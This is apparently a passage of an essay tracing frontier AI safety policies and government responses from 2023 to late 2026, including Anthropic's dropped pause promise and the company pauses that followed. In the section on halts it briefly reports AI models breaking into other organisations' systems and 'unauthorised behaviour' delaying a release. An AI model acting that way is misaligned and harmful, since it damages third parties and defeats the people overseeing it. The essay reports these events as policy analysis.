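A conditional pause answers Yudkowsky's complaint that the letter had no test for restarting. It also rewards safety work, whereas solving safety problems sooner does not shorten a pause with a fixed end date. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its own policy. It argued that the commitment gave it a direct reason to solve safety problems, since solving them would allow it to train the next model.

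But a company that makes a promise of this kind chooses the capability, the test and the safeguard, can change all of them, and judges the results itself. The promise also leaves rivals free to continue, which the letter's joint halt was meant to prevent. In 2023, Anthropic hoped that other developers would copy its policy, in what it called a "race to the top".

### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

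Other companies copied it, at least in outline. Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In May 2024, at a government summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish such policies and promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set.

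METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists four more companies that joined later, and counts twelve companies in all that had published a policy by December 2025. So at least eight of the twenty that joined had published no policy about nineteen months after the summit. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is not a neutral source, because it helped Anthropic write the first of these policies under its earlier name, ARC Evals.

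A company can also publish a framework without promising to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. These percentages are hard to interpret because aviation has had a century to develop its standards and another team might have weighted the criteria differently. The companies also generally failed to specify the capability level at which they would pause development, which is more telling than the scores. METR had found in August 2024 that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, but a threshold can trigger more tests or stronger filters without stopping a training run.

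Some of the policies contained another exception. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from an AI governance research group, reports that some companies may lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The companies reason that this would add little to the existing danger.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies have equally capable models and that releasing either with weak safeguards creates a 2% chance of disaster each year. Once company A has done so, criminals have what they need, so company B can say that weakening its own safeguards adds only 0.1%. B may be right. But once B weakens them, A can say the same about its own, and neither has much reason to restore its safeguards, even though restoring both would remove the danger.

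Anthropic had ruled out this reasoning in its 2023 policy. In a footnote about avoiding a race to the bottom, the company wrote that the danger of other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

### What Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

Anthropic had already loosened the policy several times. In 2023 it promised to work out the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, but it dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized the company for not clearly flagging the change in its main version history. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later said that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4, but that policy did not include the detailed warning-sign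 tests it had originally promised.

After these revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective that May, still describes the central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks below acceptable levels.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective 24 February 2026, does not contain the promise to stop. Anthropic split the old policy into a list of what it expects to do whatever its competitors do and a list of what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The demanding safety standards are now in the second list, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

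The reason it gave was a collective action problem. It argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest systems. That could make the world more dangerous than if nobody had stopped. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

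In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic gave three further explanations. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, politics had turned against regulation, and governments had moved slowly. Third, no company could meet the highest security standards alone. A report from the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible".

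The ambiguity is a problem for any conditional pause, because such a pause depends on a test that gives a clear yes or no. A developer with an unclear result must either stop for a danger that may not exist or continue because nobody has proved that it does. Anthropic says it chose caution and added the safeguards anyway. The burden was reasonable for ASL-3, but Anthropic doubted that it would be at higher levels.

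Version 3.0 does keep some commitments to delay in the case of models that can dramatically speed up AI research. These commitments now depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic committed to |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
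| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

The last row, which follows from what the policy leaves out, describes the situation the pause letter was written for and probably the one Anthropic is in. Anthropic promises to be careful when all its competitors are, much like a laboratory in the threshold model that waits for the others. In April 2026 the company added that it might also pause in other circumstances. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment applies. Rivals can see from this that a pause is possible, but they can't rely on it.

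Anthropic's argument is reasonable if competitors would ignore a unilateral pause, and nothing in the three years since the letter had given it much reason to expect otherwise. But the company already knew about competition in 2023, when it described the policy as one it was adopting unilaterally. It seems to have since changed its estimates of how many others would follow and how much it would lose by halting. It also wrote that no developer had yet stopped for safety while others continued, so it appears to have given up the promise before having to forgo a major training run to keep it.

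Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting this openly. It says it considered keeping the promise on paper and defining ASL-4 so loosely that it would always comply, but rejected that option as contrary to the policy's spirit. Outside pressure may also have played some part. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, reported that the Defense Secretary had threatened that same week to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic relaxed its limits on military use. They found it unclear whether the threat was connected to the dropped promise, and Anthropic was refusing to relax the military limits.

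Anthropic published several pages on why it could no longer promise to stop, whereas Google had given no reason for continuing to train Gemini in 2023. By Finnemore and Sikkink's criterion, a company that explains itself in this way recognises an expectation of restraint, so the length of Anthropic's explanation is evidence about norms. But Anthropic had made this promise to its employees and customers, and might have felt it owed them an explanation even if nobody else in the industry cared.

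### Whether nine of twelve companies moved their thresholds

By the autumn of 2026, the claim had spread that most of the industry had done something similar. According to an unsourced picture caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for caution, then moved them as competition grew.

The better-documented count is four companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies with the help of an independent panel. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named the same four, but it was reporting on the index, so it isn't independent confirmation.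 The institute also wrote the pause letter, which gives it an interest in the subject. The index is certainly right about Anthropic, whose own documents show the change.

The figure of nine in twelve may combine the nine companies in the index with the twelve that have published frameworks, though this is only a guess. It may also include companies that moved a threshold without dropping a promise to stop. In July 2026, for instance, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the revision, steady progress in the field would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It is debatable whether this clarifies the threshold or moves it, but counting every such revision could perhaps bring the total to nine. The claim remains unconfirmed without a list of the companies and the changes.

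The index's reviewers accused the four companies of "moving goalposts" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic received the highest overall grade, only a C+, and no company scored above C- for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Public criticism like this is a mild example of the informal penalties Bicchieri describes. But it came from outside reviewers working with a group that had been asking the companies to stop since 2023, so it is weak evidence of what developers expect of one another.

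### What the companies halted in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over what he saw as the industry's disregard for the danger. The same month, Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he urged the industry to develop AI more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. His competitors quickly agreed. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis called Amodei's approach the right path. Musk, the only one of the four who had signed the pause letter, also endorsed it.

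Altman went further that month at the United Nations Security Council, where he said that developers should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that people would remain in control of them (ANI, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). This was close to the letter's lasting rule about confidence in a system's safety, but he didn't say who would judge whether a developer had met the condition.

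These endorsements required no sacrifice by themselves, and the Washington Post observed, according to ANI, that the leading companies kept releasing advanced models afterward. But OpenAI and Anthropic also held some work back.

| Company | What it halted or delayed | When | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 2026 | Not stated in press accounts | Safety and security work |
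| OpenAI | Rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Not stated in press accounts | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic | Early training of its next model | Announced 30 November | At least six weeks, from November to January | Higher safety and security standards |
| Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Announced 30 November | Not stated in press accounts | To let safety measures keep up |
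| Anthropic | Use of newly trained models in AI research | Announced 30 November | 14 days for each model | To limit AI that improves its own successors |

Of these, OpenAI's September pause came closest to the letter's request, since it stopped the training of the company's most capable models. It differed in that OpenAI stopped alone, on its own terms, after a series of security failures. The halt to GPT-6.1 Astra came later than the letter's drafters had wanted, when OpenAI had already built the model and was preparing to release it.

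Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in a second essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei wrote that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay, and that the company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

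Six weeks is less than a quarter of what the letter asked for, but Amodei considered it substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by waiting six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as saying the setbacks had led to "costly delays". Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, so it now had to answer to public shareholders.

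It is difficult for outsiders to check what Anthropic gave up by pausing, because only Anthropic knows whether it could have begun training in November or whether hardware or staffing would have delayed the work anyway. The release pause is also less complete than it sounds, since Scripps News notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to its most advanced ones. Even so, a company that diverts senior engineers from its next product gives something up, which is better evidence of restraint than a signature was in 2023.

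Amodei distinguished the delay from a general halt. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and the technology would bring great benefits. He believed that developers could build it safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. This is still a conditional promise, but it depends on the company's own judgment and lacks the test that made the 2023 version informative.

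He wanted the law to provide what the promise lacked. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block training as well as release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, which would partly solve the verification problem from 2023.

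OpenAI published its own essay, "People must remain in control of the future", at about the same time. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the essay proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. It also proposed that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This second proposal is a conditional pause for the whole industry. OpenAI wanted shared standards so that progress could continue without "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", a passage quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

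OpenAI also suggested a way to measure the thresholds, which is a number called perplexity. It shows how well a language model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

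A developer can track perplexity throughout training, which is an advantage over the letter's "more powerful than GPT-4". Perplexity also reflects better methods, which a count of operations misses. But the result depends on the text and on how the model divides words into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both before comparing figures. As a general measure of prediction, perplexity also doesn't show whether a model can design a weapon or break into a network. OpenAI proposed using it alongside other tests and basing the first threshold mainly on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

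The essay concludes that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to the same. In early December 2026, this was still a proposal. No shared standard existed, and Anthropic planned to start training its next model in January.

### What caused the pauses

If the 2023 texts had changed the companies' norms, one might expect the companies to mention them. Neither version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy nor the announcement explaining it cites either text. Anthropic's 2023 policy credits Paul Christiano and ARC Evals for its framework, along with government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Press accounts of the two companies' latest essays don't mention the letter or the statement, but Amodei's essay is more than 4,000 words long and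 could refer to either in passing.

Some of the ideas were also circulating inside the companies before the extinction statement. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, online by early April 2023, OpenAI wrote that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". In May, about a week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues called for an international inspection body. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reports that they also raised the possibility of a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capability. The pause letter, published two months earlier, may have encouraged them. But the letter had quoted OpenAI on limiting the growth of computing power, so the influence could have run both ways.

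People often forget where they learned a norm, so the missing citations don't rule out an influence from 2023. The timing is a bigger difficulty. If a norm inherited from 2023 had been strong, it should have led Anthropic to keep its promise in February 2026, when doing so required no immediate sacrifice. Anthropic withdrew the promise that month, and the restraint came in the autumn, after the break-ins.

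The incidents fit that timing much better. They also fit the reasons OpenAI gave, which were safety and security work in one case and unauthorised behaviour in the other. Amodei denied that any incident prompted Anthropic's delay, but he may have meant only that no new failure had triggered that decision. His September essay followed the break-ins, and the November measures built on it. The events of 2026 looked much like the process LeCun had described in 2023, when he argued that engineers make technology safer by responding to small accidents.

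Commercial interest could explain part of the response. A company whose models attack other people's computers may face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has reason to fix the problem even if it feels no duty to anyone. Some of Anthropic's safety work also protected its property, since the new clusters make it harder for thieves to copy its models and methods. And a developer near the front of the race would benefit if everyone behind it had to slow down as well. But both companies said they had lost something by holding back. A firm concerned only with its reputation could also have strengthened its public products while continuing to train the next model in secret.

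Fear of regulation is harder to assess. Anthropic listed the political climate among its reasons for rewriting the policy in February, which suggests that voluntary promises are easier to keep when a company expects the law to impose them on everyone soon. But in November Amodei proposed that officials should be able to block the company's internal training, which a company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do. His proposal went well beyond the voluntary accord Anthropic and others had already signed with the White House. He may have expected some law and wanted to influence it, as critics had suspected of the industry's leaders in 2023.

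An inherited norm might explain the form the response took. After a security failure, an ordinary software company repairs the fault and keeps developing its next product, but OpenAI suspended training and Anthropic postponed it. By then, developers had spent three years writing policies that treated a halt to training as a proper response to danger, even if most had not said exactly when they would halt. The pause letter had helped make that idea familiar, but it came more directly from Anthropic and ARC Evals' work on conditional commitments. Amodei still felt the need to tell readers that he was not calling for a pause.

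## What governments did, and how much can be traced to the two texts

The pause letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly arrange a pause themselves. No government imposed one, but many took other steps on AI in the following year. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre pointed to an American executive order, a summit in Britain and the European Union's AI Act, but he did not say that the letter had caused any of them. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute's *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) claimed only that the letter had helped "propel forward discussions around AI risks".

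The institute had good reason to be modest. One widely quoted estimate put ChatGPT at 100 million users by January 2023, two months after its launch. Politicians would have had to respond to ChatGPT even without an open letter.

### How to tell whether a text mattered

It is reasonable to credit one of the texts with a government act only if something connects them, such as officials citing the text, someone who wrote or signed it taking part in the act, or a record of its backers meeting the people who made the decision. Similar content isn't enough, because many people were proposing audits and watermarks in 2023.

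Even when a government's action is clearly connected to one of the texts, the text may have made no difference. A prime minister who has already chosen a policy may quote a famous warning to strengthen a speech. One therefore has to consider other possible causes, especially ChatGPT's popularity or a law already in draft. Dates are often the best evidence, since the letter can't have caused anything a government announced before the letter appeared.

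One response that can be traced to the pause letter came from UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and scientific agency. On 30 March 2023, the day after the letter reached the press, UNESCO called on governments to put its ethical framework for AI into effect immediately. Fox News' *UN agency calls on governments to implement global ethical framework for AI* quotes the agency as saying it was "high time to implement the strategies". CGTN's *UN urges AI ethics recommendation enforcement after GPT-4 pause call* (2023) reports that UNESCO's appeal followed the call for a pause. The Future of Life Institute wrote the same month that UNESCO had "leveraged our letter" to urge its members to move faster on AI ethics.

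But the framework, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dates from 23 November 2021, sixteen months earlier. The agency said that it already provided all the necessary safeguards, which gives little support to a moratorium. The letter probably explains why UNESCO spoke that week, but the institute gave no example of a government that moved faster as a result.

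### Britain

The British government has the best-documented connection to either text. The day after the extinction statement appeared, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". A week later he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

Sunak (2023) read out the full statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, which he gave at the Royal Society in London in October, a few days before the summit. He said that some experts thought the danger would never arise and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. But when so many of the biggest developers were warning of such risks, he argued, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He then presented his policies as that action. The citation is very explicit for a politician, and the speech suggests that the company heads' signatures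 mattered more to him than the professors' did.

However, Sunak had heard the same warning before the statement came out. On 24 May, he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street, and according to the government's account, the risks they discussed included "existential threats". All three executives signed the statement six days later. Sunak might have acted on that conversation alone, but a public list of hundreds of experts made it easier to defend a policy that could otherwise have looked eccentric.

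Some of the policies were also older than the statement. Neither text can have led the government to create its taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The government announced the taskforce in a review of foreign and security policy on 13 March, nine days before the date on the pause letter, and gave it £100 million in April.

The texts may have had more influence on what the taskforce became. In April, ministers spoke of building British capability and helping the economy adopt AI safely. In June they appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. He had signed the pause letter and published an essay in the Financial Times that spring arguing for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI". By September, Bengio, who had helped with the letter and signed both texts, was on the taskforce's advisory board. Krueger, who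 had proposed the extinction statement, was helping to plan its research. The government had by then renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its main work was testing advanced models for dangerous abilities.

In October, Sunak announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute, which took over the taskforce's work. He said that only the companies were testing their systems and that they should not be "marking their own homework". This resembles the pause letter's demand for independent experts, but the letter called for them to audit and oversee the safety rules for a training run. The institute tested models that companies chose to share and had no power to stop the companies.

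The people involved are good evidence that the network behind the two texts shaped British policy, but weaker evidence that the texts themselves did. Hogarth had followed the field for years and co-wrote a well-known annual report on it, so ministers could have chosen him without the letter. Signing it evidently did not disqualify him, which suggests that people in government now considered it a respectable thing to have done.

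The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the United States, China and the European Union took part. By Aguirre's count, 28 countries signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, which says that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It does not use the word extinction or promise any pause. Governments agreed to cooperate on research and testing. They also commissioned an international scientific report, which Bengio chaired. Sunak had modelled the idea on the panel that assesses climate science. The next summit produced the Seoul commitments.

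Sunak had quoted the statement but did not conclude from it that restraint was needed. In the October speech he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He also announced that the government was putting almost a billion pounds into a supercomputer, partly to encourage entrepreneurs to start AI businesses in Britain. Nearly three years later, in September 2026, the government's update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier AI.

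### The United States

Washington's first official reaction to the pause letter came on 30 March 2023, when a reporter asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories wanted. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Jean-Pierre turned instead to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from October 2022, which she said had already addressed the challenges the letter raised. She mentioned a "comprehensive process" five times and said she had nothing to announce.

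The reporter then read out Yudkowsky's prediction that without an indefinite halt "literally everyone on Earth will die". The room laughed, and Jean-Pierre thanked him for the drama. Five days later, President Biden met his science advisers to discuss AI. *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address* (Miller, 2023) reports that when asked whether AI was dangerous, Biden answered, "It remains to be seen. Could be".

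Officials treated the extinction statement more soberly. On 31 May, a reporter asked John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Council Coordinator* (2023), he answered that there was "promise, and there's peril" and that the administration was taking this "extremely seriously". No laughter is recorded, although a question about AI killing everyone had drawn laughter two months earlier. The warnings themselves differed, since Yudkowsky had predicted certain death while the statement only ranked a risk, but the change in reaction fits the Center for AI Safety's aim of making the subject easier to raise.

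As evidence of action, Kirby cited a meeting on 4 May at which Vice President Kamala Harris told the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic that they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe. Biden dropped in. PBS's *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress* reports that he had been "extensively briefed on ChatGPT", and ChatGPT itself is an obvious alternative explanation for the meeting. The extinction statement came almost four weeks later, so it played no part. The pause letter could have played one, but the administration did not say so.

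The voluntary commitments of 21 July 2023 came out of these contacts. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test new models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect model parameters from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful than any released at the time, and the published text names GPT-4 as an example of the existing frontier.

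That limit is worded much like the pause letter, but it may have come from elsewhere, because companies had their own reason to exempt models already on sale, and GPT-4 was the obvious benchmark. Unlike under the letter's proposed pause, a developer could still train a more powerful model as long as it tested the model before release. The government attached no penalties, although companies can face them under American consumer law for breaking a public promise.

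Meta and Amazon joined the commitments at the White House's invitation, although neither company's leaders had signed the extinction statement. In doing so, they agreed to considerably more than the statement's signatories had. This gave other companies better evidence than a list of signatures that their rivals would accept shared rules.

#### Biden's executive order

The executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023 went further because it imposed a legal duty. Using a Cold War law on defence production, it required companies to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. They had to report how they protected the model and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The limit for a cluster was a theoretical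 speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, at which a run big enough to report would take

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or less than twelve days. Real training never reaches a cluster's theoretical speed, so it would take longer.

These rules match the letter's second governance measure, tracking capable systems and large pools of computing power, more closely than anything else a government did that year. Yet the order cites neither text. Its definition of a dangerous model includes one that could evade human control through deception. Both texts had helped publicise that worry, but researchers had been writing about it for much longer.

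The only documented meeting was in June 2023, when Biden met AI experts in San Francisco, including Tristan Harris, a campaigner against harmful technology and one of the letter's leading signatories. Several of the others were known for work on bias, education and child safety, subjects the executive order covers at length. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI, which the president watched at Camp David that year, had also added to his worries. The letter may have added to the pressure for an order, but nothing shows that the order depended on it.

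The order's reporting threshold was about 4.8 times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4. By the same estimates, even Gemini Ultra reached only half the threshold. A company could therefore have trained a model well beyond the letter's limit without reporting it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Grok-3, which probably exceeded the threshold, came out the following month. xAI may have had to report it before the order was revoked, because the order also covered planned and ongoing training.

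The order is no longer in effect, but California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

### The European Union

"A call to action on very powerful AI" (Members of the European Parliament, 2023) was the most direct official answer to the pause letter. Twelve members published it in April 2023. Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who were steering the EU's AI Act through the parliament, signed first, and the other ten came from across the political groups negotiating the act.

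They wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns and accepted its "core message", which they took to mean that powerful AI needed significant political attention, but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They did not endorse the six-month halt the letter requested. They promised to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act and asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a world summit. They also urged companies to feel an "ever-increasing sense of responsibility" and to keep control of the AI they were building. They used the word "restraint" only in a request to other countries, including undemocratic ones.

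Responding to the charge of alarmism, Tegmark said that a key goal of the letter "was really to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation" (China Daily, 2023). He said this less than a month after the letter, long before anyone could be sure that no pause would happen, so the account of its aims he gave that September looks less like an afterthought. The two accounts are not quite the same, though, since in September he spoke of making it safe for people to voice their fears.

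The EU was working on the AI Act before the letter appeared. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight* noted that it had been in draft for nearly two years when the twelve replied. In December 2022, the EU's national governments agreed on a version that covered general-purpose AI. The twelve attributed their own second thoughts to the sudden public availability of powerful AI that generates complex content, rather than to the letter. ChatGPT had made it obvious that a law built around specific uses, such as screening job applicants, would miss a system that people could use for almost anything.

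The European Parliament's negotiators made a public promise that explicitly referred to the letter. The parliament adopted rules for foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy wanted to replace binding rules with codes of conduct, and the negotiators resisted. They might have resisted without the promise, but having made it, they could be held to it. It is more plausible that the letter had influence in this way than that it inspired the AI Act.

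The Act's compute threshold has a different origin. Negotiators added it in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden's order had used one. It was not in the parliament's June text, and the letter had named no figure that they could have copied. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold and about half the estimate for GPT-4. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The rule therefore covers some less powerful models that the letter's limit exempted, but it requires much less of developers.

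The extinction statement played an even smaller part. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, quoted the whole sentence to the parliament as a warning about "very real threats". She then said the AI Act came from a promise in her own 2019 political guidelines. She also called for an international scientific panel on AI, as Sunak did the following month. Both leaders quoted a warning about extinction and, in the same speech, announced more public computing power for training AI. Von der Leyen offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's public supercomputers.

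### The letter's measures compared with the law

Besides the pause, the letter listed seven governance measures as a minimum. The table sets each beside its nearest equivalent in late 2026.

| Measure | Nearest law or institution | Does it predate the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory authorities for AI | The European AI Office, set up in 2024 | Partly: the 2021 draft of the AI Act proposed a European AI board |
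| Tracking of capable systems and large pools of computing power | The AI Act's notification rule for models above 10²⁵ operations; no equivalent for computing power since Trump revoked Biden's order | No |
| Provenance and watermarking | China's labelling rules; the AI Act's duty to mark synthetic content | Yes: China's first rules took effect in January 2023 |
| Auditing and certification | The AI Act's checks on high-risk systems, not yet in application; voluntary outside audits in the United States | Partly: the checks were in the 2021 draft |
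| Liability for harm | The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software | Yes: the Commission proposed it in September 2022 |
| Public money for safety research | Britain's AI Security Institute, as the AI Safety Institute has been called since 2025 | Partly: the taskforce it grew from was announced nine days earlier |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | No close equivalent | – |

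Only the tracking of large models is both in force and clearly newer than the letter. The other measures had roots in earlier work, and the Future of Life Institute was in effect asking governments to speed up work that some had already begun. It acknowledged this in March 2023, when it listed the AI Act, a proposed EU directive on AI liability and an American framework for managing AI risks among the initiatives it already supported. Because its requests built on existing work, they were likely to look like accurate predictions later.

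The letter called on governments to "dramatically accelerate" work on AI liability and checks on high-risk systems. The European Commission instead dropped the AI liability directive in 2025. The revised rules on defective products survive, but they cover a narrower range of harms and apply only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The National Law Review reported that a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the checks on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

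Governments probably fell furthest short of the letter's wording on audits. The drafters wanted independent experts to oversee the design of the most powerful systems. The EU's certification scheme was written mainly for uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and the British institute depends heavily on companies' cooperation.

### Whether any government ordered a moratorium

No government ordered the moratorium. The closest measure that spring came from Italy. At the end of March 2023, within two days of the first press reports of the letter, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The order did not stop OpenAI from training new models. The regulator was acting under an existing privacy law, not responding to the letter. It cited a recent data leak, the lack of a legal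 basis for collecting training data and the absence of age checks.

In the week of the pause letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington research group whose head had signed it, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop OpenAI from releasing new versions of GPT. The commission did not impose a ban, but that summer it opened an investigation of OpenAI into possible harm to consumers.

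China published draft rules for generative AI two weeks after the letter and brought a milder version into force in August 2023. The final rules required companies offering such services to the public to pass security reviews but exempted research and development that had not reached the public, which was roughly the distinction LeCun had wanted.

A year after the letter, a report for the US State Department proposed limits on AI training. The Future of Life Institute recommended the report in its March 2024 newsletter, noting that it suggested banning training above a certain level of computing power to avert threats up to "extinction-level". The department had commissioned it from a small firm, Gladstone AI, in late 2022, before either text existed. Neither the Biden administration nor Congress adopted the ban.

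The EU has since acquired the strongest standing powers over powerful models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk. The Commission has no express authority to halt a training run, especially one outside the EU, so a company could finish training a model that it was unable to sell in Europe. These powers could still influence decisions about training, since few developers would want to spend billions on a model they couldn't offer to 450 million people.

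### The accord and the dialogue of September 2026

In 2023 the pause letter had looked to governments to restrain companies caught in a race. By September 2026 the heads of several of those companies were themselves asking to slow down. The New Indian Express reports that President Trump responded by writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that casting doubt on AI development could benefit China. Schmidt had said the same of the pause in 2023.

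About two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

The external auditor is the part of the accord that most resembles the letter, and it goes somewhat beyond the testing that companies promised Biden in 2023. Musk, who owns xAI, had signed the letter, and the heads of three of the other companies' laboratories had signed the extinction statement, but the connection to the 2023 texts is weak. The companies all had more pressing reasons by then, any of which explains the accord better than a three-year-old petition. OpenAI's models had broken into another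 company's systems that July, Amodei had published his call to slow down less than three weeks before the accord, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry.

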